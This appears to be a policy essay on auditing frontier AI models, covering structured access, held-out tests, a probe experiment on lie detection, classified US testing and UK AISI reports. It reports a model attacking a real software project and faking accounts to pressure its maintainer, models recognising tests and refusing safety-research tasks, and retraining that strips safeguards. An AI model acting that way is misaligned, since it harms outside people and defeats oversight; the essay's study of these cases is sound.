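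Open weights allow the best public audits for questions about the model itself. They give every researcher white-box access without the need for permission, so researchers can look for hidden abilities and repeat each other's experiments on an identical file, which the company can't quietly change between tests. With a closed model, the company may alter or retire the version a researcher tested, and then nobody outside can repeat the work.

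Many audit questions concern things that a model's weights don't reveal, such as what data the company used, whether it ignored a warning from its staff, or how it monitors more capable models that it hasn't released. OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, but before release it ran its own experiments to assess their dangers. METR reviewed the methods and recommended changes, which outsiders could not have done by downloading the weights afterwards. Publishing weights is also irreversible, so any dangerous ability that researchers find will remain available to everyone who has a copy.

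The AI Futures Project's plan shows that openness about research doesn't require open weights. As Cotra describes it, outsiders could see the training code and run experiments on the models, but the weights would remain secure, even from the companies' own researchers. Auditors could then examine how a company built a model without anyone being given a copy.

### Unreleased models

Critics object that public testing comes too late because it covers only products a company has already released. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment. For risks from misalignment, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than assessments of a single model at its release.

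The objection is correct about safe harbours and open weights, but it doesn't apply to Cotra's proposal, under which investigators would work inside companies and then publish what they find. They would need the deep access that supporters of confidential audits want, but the public would learn more afterwards. A company that expects more publication may grant less access, which would leave the investigator with less to publish.

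### Leaked test questions

Publishing a test can also make it less reliable. Developers gather much of their training text from the internet, so a model may memorise published questions and answers. This can make the model look more capable than it is on a test of dangerous abilities. It can also hide a danger on a test of safe behaviour, because the model may refuse the published requests but comply with similar ones it hasn't seen.

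Evaluators can partly address this problem by holding out a set of test questions that they never publish, while publishing the method, the scoring rules and some sample questions. If they write 1,000 questions of similar difficulty and publish a random half, they can later compare a model's scores on the two halves. With *n* questions in each half and a share *q* of correct answers, chance alone typically produces a gap of about √(2*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*). With 500 questions in each half and a score near 75%, that is about 2.7 percentage points. A three-point gap could therefore easily be luck, but a model that scores ten points higher on the published half has very probably seen those questions or close copies.

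In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison by writing new questions to match a popular public test of school mathematics. Some model families did noticeably worse on the new questions, but the leading models of the time showed little sign of having memorised the old ones.

Held-out questions can still leak when evaluators use them, because a closed model usually runs on its developer's computers, where the developer may be able to read the questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy as much as model owners do, and that current methods protect evaluators particularly poorly. A contract can forbid the developer from storing the questions or training on them, but the evaluator may have no way to check that the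 developer complies.

Secret questions also make a test harder to verify, since outsiders can't see whether the questions are sensible or the answer key is right. An evaluator can let a second evaluator inspect the questions and answers, and can publish old questions when it replaces them. Readers could then check the test, though often only after the company had replaced the model. Even late publication may be unsafe for questions about biological weapons.

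## The case for structured access, and how much access audits need

Publishing a model's weights lets any researcher study the model, but it also gives everyone a copy. Supporters of structured access want researchers to be able to study a model without receiving its weights. Under this approach, the company keeps the model on its own computers, and approved outsiders work with it through channels that allow some actions and block others.

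Structured access determines what auditors can see, but not how much they publish. A researcher could publish every result while the weights stay private, so the approach can appeal to supporters of both confidential and public audits. Its value depends on whether auditors get enough access to find a serious problem, and on who decides which outsiders get access.

### Lending the tool and keeping the blueprint

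Shevlane (2022) set out the idea of structured access during a debate about whether researchers should publish AI models that could do harm. He argued that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use. A company can let people use the tool in limited ways while keeping the information they would need to build another.

Publishing only part of a model doesn't let its developer control how people use it. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they released the model without the code it needed to generate text. Users who found substitute code online could then use the model without restriction, and the researchers couldn't take it back. A company that keeps the model and gives people access to it can change its rules, monitor use and close accounts.

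Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI let approved customers use over the internet. He suggested that safety researchers could have more access than customers. They might send the company a program that analyses the model's internals, which the company would run for them and return the results. Alternatively, the company could let trusted researchers use the internals directly if they agreed not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model.

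For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed AI researchers about the access they needed and reviewed the kinds of access earlier studies used. They found that lack of access often limited research, but that needs varied greatly between research areas. They recommended a "research API", an interface through which outsiders' software could send requests to a private model.

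The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues recently suggested three levels. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. Grey-box access with substantial information would suit a model with significantly greater abilities. They would reserve white-box access with comprehensive information for cases such as a step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result. They believe these levels match the code's own terms, but the code doesn't state this explicitly.

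### How the controls work

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model's safety training removed its knowledge of dangerous pathogens or only taught it to refuse questions about them. One way to find out is to retrain the model to answer, which requires much more access than a chat window provides.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes controls that could make such a test safer. The report draws on discussions with 39 experts and was published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, with support from Google. Under these controls, the company would first screen the auditor's staff and check the auditor's security, then open an account that works only for the agreed task. The auditor would retrain the model in a sealed environment on the company's servers, while software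 logged each session. The account would expire automatically, and the contract would require the auditor to destroy leftover data and to tell the company about any dangerous ability within a set number of hours. The auditor might leave with the scores, but without the retrained model or its answers.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any analysis on the weights but can't copy them. Some results reveal the weights anyway, which makes it hard to decide what the auditor may take away. A small subset of the weights is probably safe to share, but the products of weights and activations may let someone reconstruct the model. The paper therefore calls for a process in which the company can object to a particular request and someone rules on the objection. It also describes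 how auditors could make fewer sensitive requests by developing their tests on a mock model with full access, then submitting the finished tests to run on the real one.

When an interface is too restrictive, auditors can work in a secure room at the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material on-site to only some members of the audit team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly, though the auditor would depend on the summary being complete. Cryptographic tools might one day enforce some of these rules, but they are still inefficient for very large computations.

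The controls need to vary with the kind of access. Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind, because an attacker could remove safeguards or plant a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. They rate even ordinary queries as high-risk in one respect, because someone could learn how to bypass the safeguards. The ratings are only indicative, and are based on published research, known incidents and expert opinion.

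These risks should be compared with those companies already take by trusting employees with the same secrets. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be more likely than auditors to carry know-how to a competitor, since AI companies regularly recruit from each other. That is a good reason to hold auditors to roughly the same standard as staff, and to doubt a company that says no outsider could safely see what hundreds of its engineers see every day.

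### The EU's law on access to platform data

EU law already provides a form of structured access to large online platforms and search engines. Article 40 of the 2022 Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers obtain non-public data from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research has to help people understand the risks these services pose to society, or judge the companies' measures against those risks.

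Researchers apply to a national regulator instead of to the platform. They have to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, and show that they can protect the data and need it for their project. They also have to commit to publishing their results free of charge. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a request for the data.

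The platform has 15 days to ask for a change, and can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if access would create significant weaknesses in its security or in the protection of confidential information such as trade secrets. It also has to propose another way to provide the data. The regulator then decides. Since October 2025, more detailed rules have covered the application process and technical arrangements such as secure environments for sensitive data.

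Under this law, the platform keeps its records but doesn't control who may see them. It can't choose friendly researchers, and it can't refuse a critic without giving a reason that the regulator accepts. The duty to publish also makes the findings public even when the data stays secret.

It would need changes before it could serve as a template for frontier AI audits. Lawmakers designed it mainly for data, which a platform can extract once and place in a secure environment. An auditor of an AI model needs to run experiments, often many times, which takes computing power and help from the company's engineers. Platform researchers also choose their own questions, while an audit has to cover the risks that matter most, including those that no academic is studying.

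### Why questions and answers may not be enough

Building interfaces to a model's internals is worthwhile only if auditors learn something from them that they couldn't learn by asking it questions. When Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024, outside auditors of the leading private models had mostly worked with black-box access, and companies had an interest in keeping it that way. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs.

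Casper and colleagues gave several reasons why queries alone are not enough for an audit. A model can receive so many different inputs that an auditor can test only a tiny fraction of them, so testing can prove that a failure exists but can't rule out others. The auditor also can't tell from queries alone whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it.

With white-box access, an auditor can calculate gradients, which show how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use them to search for inputs that produce harmful answers instead of guessing. The auditor can also retrain the model, which can bring back abilities that safety training suppressed. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples almost completely undid a model's safety training.

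Access to a model's internals can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a model tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare the model's answers to many questions, but white-box access also lets the auditor look for signs of the user's politics in the model's activations. If nobody can find any, the model is much less likely to be tailoring its answers.

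Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see "outside-the-box" information, such as training data, code and the results of the company's own tests. This information can show auditors where to look and whether the company took shortcuts.

The paper's evidence was less one-sided than its title suggests. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using white-box access to an open model, then tried them on the private models. A black-box auditor can use the same attacks. The methods for interpreting a model's internals were also imperfect, as the paper acknowledged.

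Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argued that auditors need at least black-box access. Querying a system gives concrete evidence of what it does, and the same test works on systems of any design. Queries also expose less of the company's intellectual property. The paper left open when an auditor needs more access, which is a better question than whether black-box access is sufficient in general.

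A 2025 auditing game tested how much access auditors need for one kind of problem, discovering an objective hidden in a model. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while a team limited to an API did not. The result supports Casper and colleagues, but it doesn't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference. That distinction matters because a company could let auditors search its training data in a secure room without building an interface to the weights. The teams may also have differed in skill.

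Goyal and colleagues also cite an experiment in which lie detectors that used a model's internals did only slightly better than black-box ones. Researchers would have to vary access systematically and hold everything else fixed to find out when it matters.

### An experiment on access, data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues did this in November 2026 for three audit tasks, varying the auditor's access, amount of data and computing power. Their simulated auditor was a probe, a small neural network that they trained on examples with known answers and then tested on new ones. They ran every combination of access, data and probe size 64 times, with different data and random starting points, to separate real effects from luck.

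**Measuring unfairness.** In the first task, the probe estimated how differently a model treats two groups. If a model approves 60% of one group and 40% of another, the gap is 20 percentage points. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, which sort inputs into two classes, and gave them gaps of various sizes. The probe received between 4 and 100 of a classifier's responses.

More data reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points for all but the smallest probes, and a larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10. Access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who sees enough outputs has nearly all the information the task requires.

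The second task was to catch a dishonest developer's false answers. When the auditor asked how a classifier responded to one input, the developer sometimes reported its response to a different input. The researchers trained 1,500 more small classifiers and chose each false response so that it reversed the true answer but had a similar level of confidence.

The measure of success was the probability that the probe rated a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the classifier's final answers, the probe scored about 0.5 however much data or computing power it had. On average, access to the raw confidence score added 0.08. The hidden layer nearest the output, an intermediate stage of the network's calculation, added 0.06, and the one nearest the input added another 0.05. Beyond about 100 queries per classifier,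 more data made little difference.

The result depended on how carefully the developer cheated. In another version of the experiment, the researchers chose the false responses in a simpler way, and the raw confidence scores were enough to catch nearly all of them. An auditor therefore needs more access to catch a careful cheat than a careless one. A company that controls the interface might also falsify the internal data, though Goyal and colleagues think faking many layers consistently would be harder than changing one answer.

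**Detecting lies.** The third task used four language models that anyone can download: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (the numbers give their sizes in billions of parameters). The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, an existing collection in which hidden instructions told the models to answer truthfully or to deceive. A false reply counted as a lie only if the model normally got that question right. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the hidden instructions.

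At the lowest level of access, the probe had only the text of the reply. The next level added a summary of the probabilities the model assigned to the words it wrote, and further levels added hidden layers, starting near the output. The probe was trained on 100 to 3,000 transcripts.

The first hidden layer raised the average score by 0.13, and each later one added 0.01 or less. A company could therefore design an interface that exposes only one layer, which would provide most of the benefit while revealing less than the whole model does. By contrast, a probe 25 times as large improved the score by at most 0.035 when trained on 3,000 transcripts.

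### Trading access for more transcripts

If more data can replace access, a company that won't expose its model's internals could offer an auditor more data instead. For Mistral, for example, the largest probe scored 0.849 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With word probabilities but no hidden layer, it scored 0.691 on 100 transcripts and 0.856 on 1,000. For this model and this kind of lie, ten times as many transcripts made up for the missing layer.

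The auditor still needed the word probabilities, which many companies also withhold. With the reply text alone, 3,000 transcripts brought the score to only 0.798. The table compares the same exchange on all four models, again with the largest probe.

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, reply text only | 3,000 transcripts, with word probabilities | 100 transcripts, with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
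| **Mistral 24B** | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 |
| **Gemma 27B** | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 |
| **Llama 70B** | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 |
| **Qwen 72B** | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 |

Thirty times as many transcripts were enough to replace the hidden layer on Gemma, but not on Llama or Qwen. An auditor with only the text also came close on Gemma. On Qwen, the probe with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts ranked a lie above an honest reply about 98% of the time, compared with 88% for the probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer.

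The exchange rate therefore varies between models, and someone has to test a new model with full access to find its rate. A regulator could ask a company to let a small team do this, then set the terms for a larger group of auditors.

### Lies the probe had not seen

The probe scored high only when tested on the kind of lie it was trained on. Goyal and colleagues also tested it on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a question after the user had announced a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones.

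More access sometimes made lie detection worse. In one test, models lied by changing their usual answers to multiple-choice questions. Word probabilities gave the best scores, and adding hidden layers lowered them slightly. Probes that used hidden layers also did worse on new lies, on average, when given more data. Goyal and colleagues suggest that these probes may partly have learned to recognise the instruction to deceive, which the other settings often lacked.

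An auditor who fears that a frontier model may deceive its developers has no collection of confirmed examples to learn from and has to rely on staged lies. A probe with deep access could do extremely well on those and still miss the behaviour that prompted the audit. The auditor should therefore report the probe's score on kinds of lie it was not trained on, along with the headline score.

Other features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to real audits. The first two tasks used tiny simulated classifiers with five inputs each. The third used real language models, but only one audit objective and a ready-made set of transcripts. In all three, the researchers already knew the right answers and could train a probe on them, whereas an auditor usually has to find them out.

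The study also measured "computing power" only by the size of the probe. An auditor might instead use computing power to run thousands of conversations or search automatically for harmful prompts, and the study doesn't show how much that would help. It didn't test retraining or access to training data, which were central to Casper and colleagues' case. A better method might achieve more with the same resources, so the study's scores are a minimum for what auditors could do.

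Despite these limits, the study is good evidence against a single access rule for every audit. Goyal and colleagues want rules to specify access, data and computing power together for each audit objective. A regulator might focus on securing many queries for a fairness audit, but would have good reason to insist on access to at least one hidden layer for a deception audit.

### Who runs the gate

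Structured access could allow many more people to audit a model. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators, who see a great deal, with a large group of outside auditors, who are more independent but see less. A company can give accounts to hundreds of researchers, far more than it could embed. If it also kept the same version of the model available, researchers could repeat each other's tests, as they can with open weights.

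However, the company still runs the interface. Hurel and colleagues propose a framework in which the developer is responsible for every technical control, while evaluators share responsibility only for contracts and most of the procedures. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, which reports on a May 2026 event, describes current approaches as fragmented and largely dependent on private companies. A company could cite security to turn away a critic, and outsiders would struggle to tell a real concern from an excuse. The logs that protect the model can also show the company what an auditor is looking for.

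Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access would concentrate power in developers' hands. He replied that governments could require a minimum level of access for outside researchers, or that independent bodies could set the standards. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* similarly suggests that a neutral third party could decide which uses of a model to permit. Shevlane also imagined a central organisation that would host models from many developers and decide who could use them. This would take control of access away from the companies, but a single break-in could then expose many valuable models.

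The EU's approach to platform data seems more practical for frontier AI because the company would keep its model while a regulator decided who could study it. The regulator would need enough technical expertise to judge the company's security objections, and the power to make the company maintain a usable interface. Without such a regulator, the company can narrow or withdraw structured access when the findings become inconvenient.

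## Government testing behind classification

A government can let others test AI models, as the EU's platform law lets researchers study platform data, or it can test the models itself. Only a government can test for some dangers. To find out whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, the tester has to know which of its answers are right, and that knowledge is classified.

Governments have reasons to hide the test as well as the knowledge behind it. A list of questions about weapons would show readers which technical problems matter most, even without the answers. A published pass mark would let a developer train a model to stay just below it. Classification also lets state testers use intelligence about what attackers are trying to do without exposing their sources. Taxpayers fund the work, so the testers don't depend on the developer for their income.

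This argument works best for nuclear weapons, because states know far more about them than anyone else does. It is weaker for cyberattacks, where companies and independent researchers have much of the expertise. It hardly applies to testing whether a model would sabotage its developer's research, which has little to do with state secrets.

### Secrets on both sides

Developers also frequently give testers models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by the US standards agency NIST. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is NIST's AI testing unit. A criminal would find models without full safeguards as useful as a tester does, so testers can't pass them on.

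As a result, neither side can fully check the other's work. Suppose a government chemist marks one of a model's answers as dangerous. The company's engineers may learn that the model failed but not which sentence caused the failure, so they don't know what to fix. If the chemist made a mistake, the engineers can't prove it. One solution is for each side to share something less sensitive than the secret, such as a score or a general description of the topic.

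*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed dividing the information companies report into two categories. Only governments would receive details of how a company trains its models and what it plans to train next. Test results, incident reports and descriptions of safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contributed their own reports. The paper acknowledged that the two categories overlap considerably.

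Kolt and colleagues also listed four qualities a government body needs to receive such information: good security, technical competence, the power to act on what it learns, and independence. Classification helps with security, but it can hide a lack of the other three.

### The nuclear classifier

In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, NNSA staff tested Claude models in a secure environment for a year, then wrote a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to see it, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier that labels conversations as worrying or harmless.

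Checking the classifier was difficult because the NNSA couldn't release classified material and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used examples from the NNSA to generate artificial prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran the classifier on them and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then made improvements and repeated the process.

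The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. Since every error was a missed weapons prompt, the share of weapons prompts, *h*, must satisfy 0.052*h* = 0.038, so *h* is about 73%. In a test of 300 prompts, only about 80 would have been harmless. Even if real conversations resembled these prompts, zero false alarms in 80 would be consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 4%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

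Even a low false-alarm rate matters because very few people who ask about nuclear topics are trying to build a weapon. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 conversations are dangerous and the false-alarm rate is 1%. The classifier would catch about 95 of the dangerous conversations but also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. In real use, Anthropic found false alarms in conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who didn't know it was running.

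Outsiders can do this arithmetic, but they can't judge the list of warning signs because Anthropic's post doesn't include it. The post also gives no results from the year of testing in the secure environment. It reports how well the classifier recognises dangerous questions, but not how well Claude could have answered them.

### The US pre-release checks

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It signed the first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

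On 2 June 2026, President Trump created a more secretive process for models with advanced hacking abilities. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order, has four main steps:

1. Security agencies and the Treasury develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects government networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
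3. A developer can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which get it early to improve their defences.
4. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

The time limit was a compromise. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14.

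The process therefore rests on a presidential order and the companies' consent. By its own terms, the order cannot be used to impose a compulsory licence. However, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the arrangement is voluntary "in name only."

A week after the order, Mahasenan (2026) reported in *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models but to continue testing them. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) said the halt would last until officials had put the order into effect. Both reports come from minor outlets, and CAISI has since published at least one assessment, of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released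 in mid-June. Either the halt was temporary or it didn't cover Chinese models.

CAISI is now called CAISSI, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The change follows the president's campaign to rename AI "Super Intelligence", which Hendrix (2026) describes in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* The centre's duties include leading "unclassified evaluations" of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It also still supports some public work, such as a chemistry test that Scale AI developed through a partnership with it and published in October, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

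Much less is public about the voluntary process. The administration finished its rules around the start of August and showed them only to participating companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that the order classifies the measurement of hacking ability and doesn't require the government to publish the rules. A White House spokesperson, quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*, said that the rules being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

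Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the rules in September under the Freedom of Information Act. The government soon released 132 pages but redacted almost everything of interest, as Marcus (2026) showed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On 30 October it withheld another 30 records in full, including the seven-page framework itself. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists the government's reasons, including national security, confidential business information and the privacy of internal discussions.

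The government had to provide an index of the 30 records it withheld. It showed that 28 were messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners that the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest dated from 25 June, so officials may have begun clearing partners more than a month before they finished the rules.

The government has a good reason to hide its test questions, and perhaps the exact threshold for a covered model. It has a much weaker case for hiding all of the rules. A hacker would gain little from knowing how a company can challenge a decision or how officials choose trusted partners. The customer lists behind those choices may deserve protection, but the government could publish the criteria without naming any customers.

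### What the UK Institute publishes

The UK AI Security Institute also tests unreleased models, but it publishes many of its results. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company. The researchers varied the purpose of the work, the task, whether the model worked alone, and whether the research threatened to replace it. They found no confirmed sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, although the two newer Claude models often refused to help.

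The report also describes the weaknesses of this evidence. The researchers could read the full chain of thought of the Anthropic models but not of GPT-5. An AI grader flagged some cases as sabotage, but people reviewed a sample of them and found only false alarms. A model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it. Outsiders couldn't repeat the whole study without the pre-release model and the Institute's records of its staff using Claude, but they can see from the report why "no sabotage found" is only initial evidence.

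Models that recognise a test make such results harder to interpret. The early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be being tested in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with reasoning. In December 2026, the Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases. The figures for the two models come from different evaluations, so they don't measure a trend precisely, but the 96% figure is important for interpreting a clean result from a recent model.

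The Institute's work on hacking shows how a tester can publish a result without its method. In December, the Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that these two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Customers and ministers can learn a lot from these facts, but they would not help anyone repeat the attack.

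The Institute also disclosed conditions that made the test easier than a real attack. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. But the network was well protected, and the Institute had not planted a way in. The Institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models' hacking ability as "Critical". An outsider checking that judgement would want to know exactly how the Institute built the network and how the models got in, but an attacker would want the same details.

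### A testing incident in July

Testing can cause harm, and a tester that works in secret may be tempted to hide it. During an Institute test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The testing arrangements were partly responsible, because the model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off. The Institute says no harm resulted.

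In October, the Institute published the results of replaying the scenario in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The model didn't attack less often when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, although it often said that attacking would be harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less often but were also more likely to say they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real use. In its own published assessment, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty."

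The Institute reported its own failure in this case in useful detail, but the incident would have been hard to keep secret because it affected someone outside the test and Anthropic also knew about it. Its disclosure of the setup error in the December test is better evidence of candour because an outsider would have been unlikely to discover that error. But both examples come from a body that regularly publishes its work, so they are weak evidence of what an intelligence agency would do after a similar accident in a classified test.

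### Three objections and the replies to them

Critics object that nobody outside can check a classified test. The company may know its model's score but not whether the questions were sensible, and the public may not even learn the score. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting what AI systems produce entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence." Much the same concern applies to classified tests, because a reader who knows nothing about a test can't estimate how many serious problems it would catch.

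A published summary would partly answer this objection if it gave the test's scope and the testers' level of confidence, as Brundage and colleagues propose for private audits. The UK Institute's reports show that a government can release this kind of information. Readers of a summary couldn't spot a mistake in a secret answer key, though, so a second team with clearance would have to check the key.

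Political pressure is a more serious worry in the United States. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* points out that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports critics' concern that the government may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start. A developer whose model was delayed because it had annoyed the president would struggle to prove it without knowing how officials had treated its rivals. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of having already retaliated against AI companies that limited its use of their technology.

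More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its AI framework, as Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they warned that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government.

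Defenders of classified testing could reply that legislators can oversee secret work without publishing it. Congress already has committees that review classified intelligence in private, and they could compare how officials treated different companies. But TechRadar reported in September that Congress also lacked information about the framework. The committees would also need technical staff who could question the testers, and a right to see the cases that officials rejected as well as those they approved.

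The third objection is that the state may want the dangerous ability for itself. The NSA both protects networks and breaks into them, so a model that is very good at hacking threatens one part of its work and helps the other. The nuclear partnership also had more than one purpose. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), Anthropic and the NNSA had been looking for ways to use Claude safely in top-secret settings. CAISI's duties include ensuring US dominance of international AI standards, which gives it a reason to be harder on a Chinese model than on an American one.

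These interests give the government a reason to keep quiet about an ability it wants to exploit, or to delay telling a company about a weakness, though they don't prove that any test was biased. The order gives the final decision to the NSA. Giving it to a civilian body that doesn't use the models would reduce the conflict of interest.

Joint testing with another country could also help, because a foreign partner has less reason to protect an American company or agency. The US and UK institutes tested an Anthropic model together in 2024 and published a joint report. In a classified test, each team could check the other's questions and scoring without making them public. Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government would get early access under the new US process. But close allies may want the same hacking tools and have the same reasons to keep quiet. A rival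 government would be more independent, but the two sides would first need a way to inspect without revealing secrets, a problem arms inspectors have faced for decades.

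## Whether audits spread dangerous knowledge or expose weaknesses

A government that measures a model's hacking ability and a nonprofit that reviews a company's safeguards both acquire information that criminals, hostile states or rival companies would want. Most arguments for secrecy are based on the fear that these groups will get it. The danger depends on the kind of information and how it would leak.

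### Five channels

An audit can help the wrong people through at least five channels.

| Channel | Example | Main source | How long the danger lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful methods** | A report reprints a model's correct instructions for growing a pathogen | Disclosure | Indefinitely |
| **Targeting** | A report names the model whose filter fails on role-play requests | Disclosure | Until the company fixes the filter |
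| **Infrastructure** | A report describes an unguarded route to the servers that hold the weights | Disclosure | Until the company closes the route |
| **Help to rivals** | A report explains how a company made its training faster | Disclosure, and sometimes access | Until rivals find the method themselves |
| **Theft from the auditor** | A hacker copies the auditor's key to an unreleased model | Access | As long as the auditor holds the key |

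The risk of theft from an auditor depends on its access, so an auditor that tests only public products has little worth stealing, however much it publishes. The risks from the other channels come mainly from disclosure, although an evaluator who moves to a rival company can take training methods along without publishing anything.

The precautions differ too. Redacting a report does not protect the auditor's laptops. A company that fears theft has good reason to limit what an auditor takes away, but that fear is not a reason to stop the auditor from publishing its conclusions.

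The risk that a report helps attackers choose a target is easily overrated when the product is already on sale, since anyone can try the same trick on five chatbots in an afternoon and see which one fails. A report does more harm if it saves attackers a long search, for example by printing an input that the auditor could find only with access to the model's internals. Helping rival developers is the least direct danger. Anthropic redacted METR's November assessment partly to avoid this, but the public suffers only if the rivals who move faster as a result are also less careful.

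Access can also cause harm when the results stay secret. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during evaluations. The models were running without their cyber safeguards, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces their internet access to a mistake in setting up an outside evaluator's test environment.

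### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Publishing a weakness informs both the people who want to exploit it and those who want to fix it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) proposes a way to judge which side gains more. The paper is about AI research, but the same reasoning applies to audit findings.

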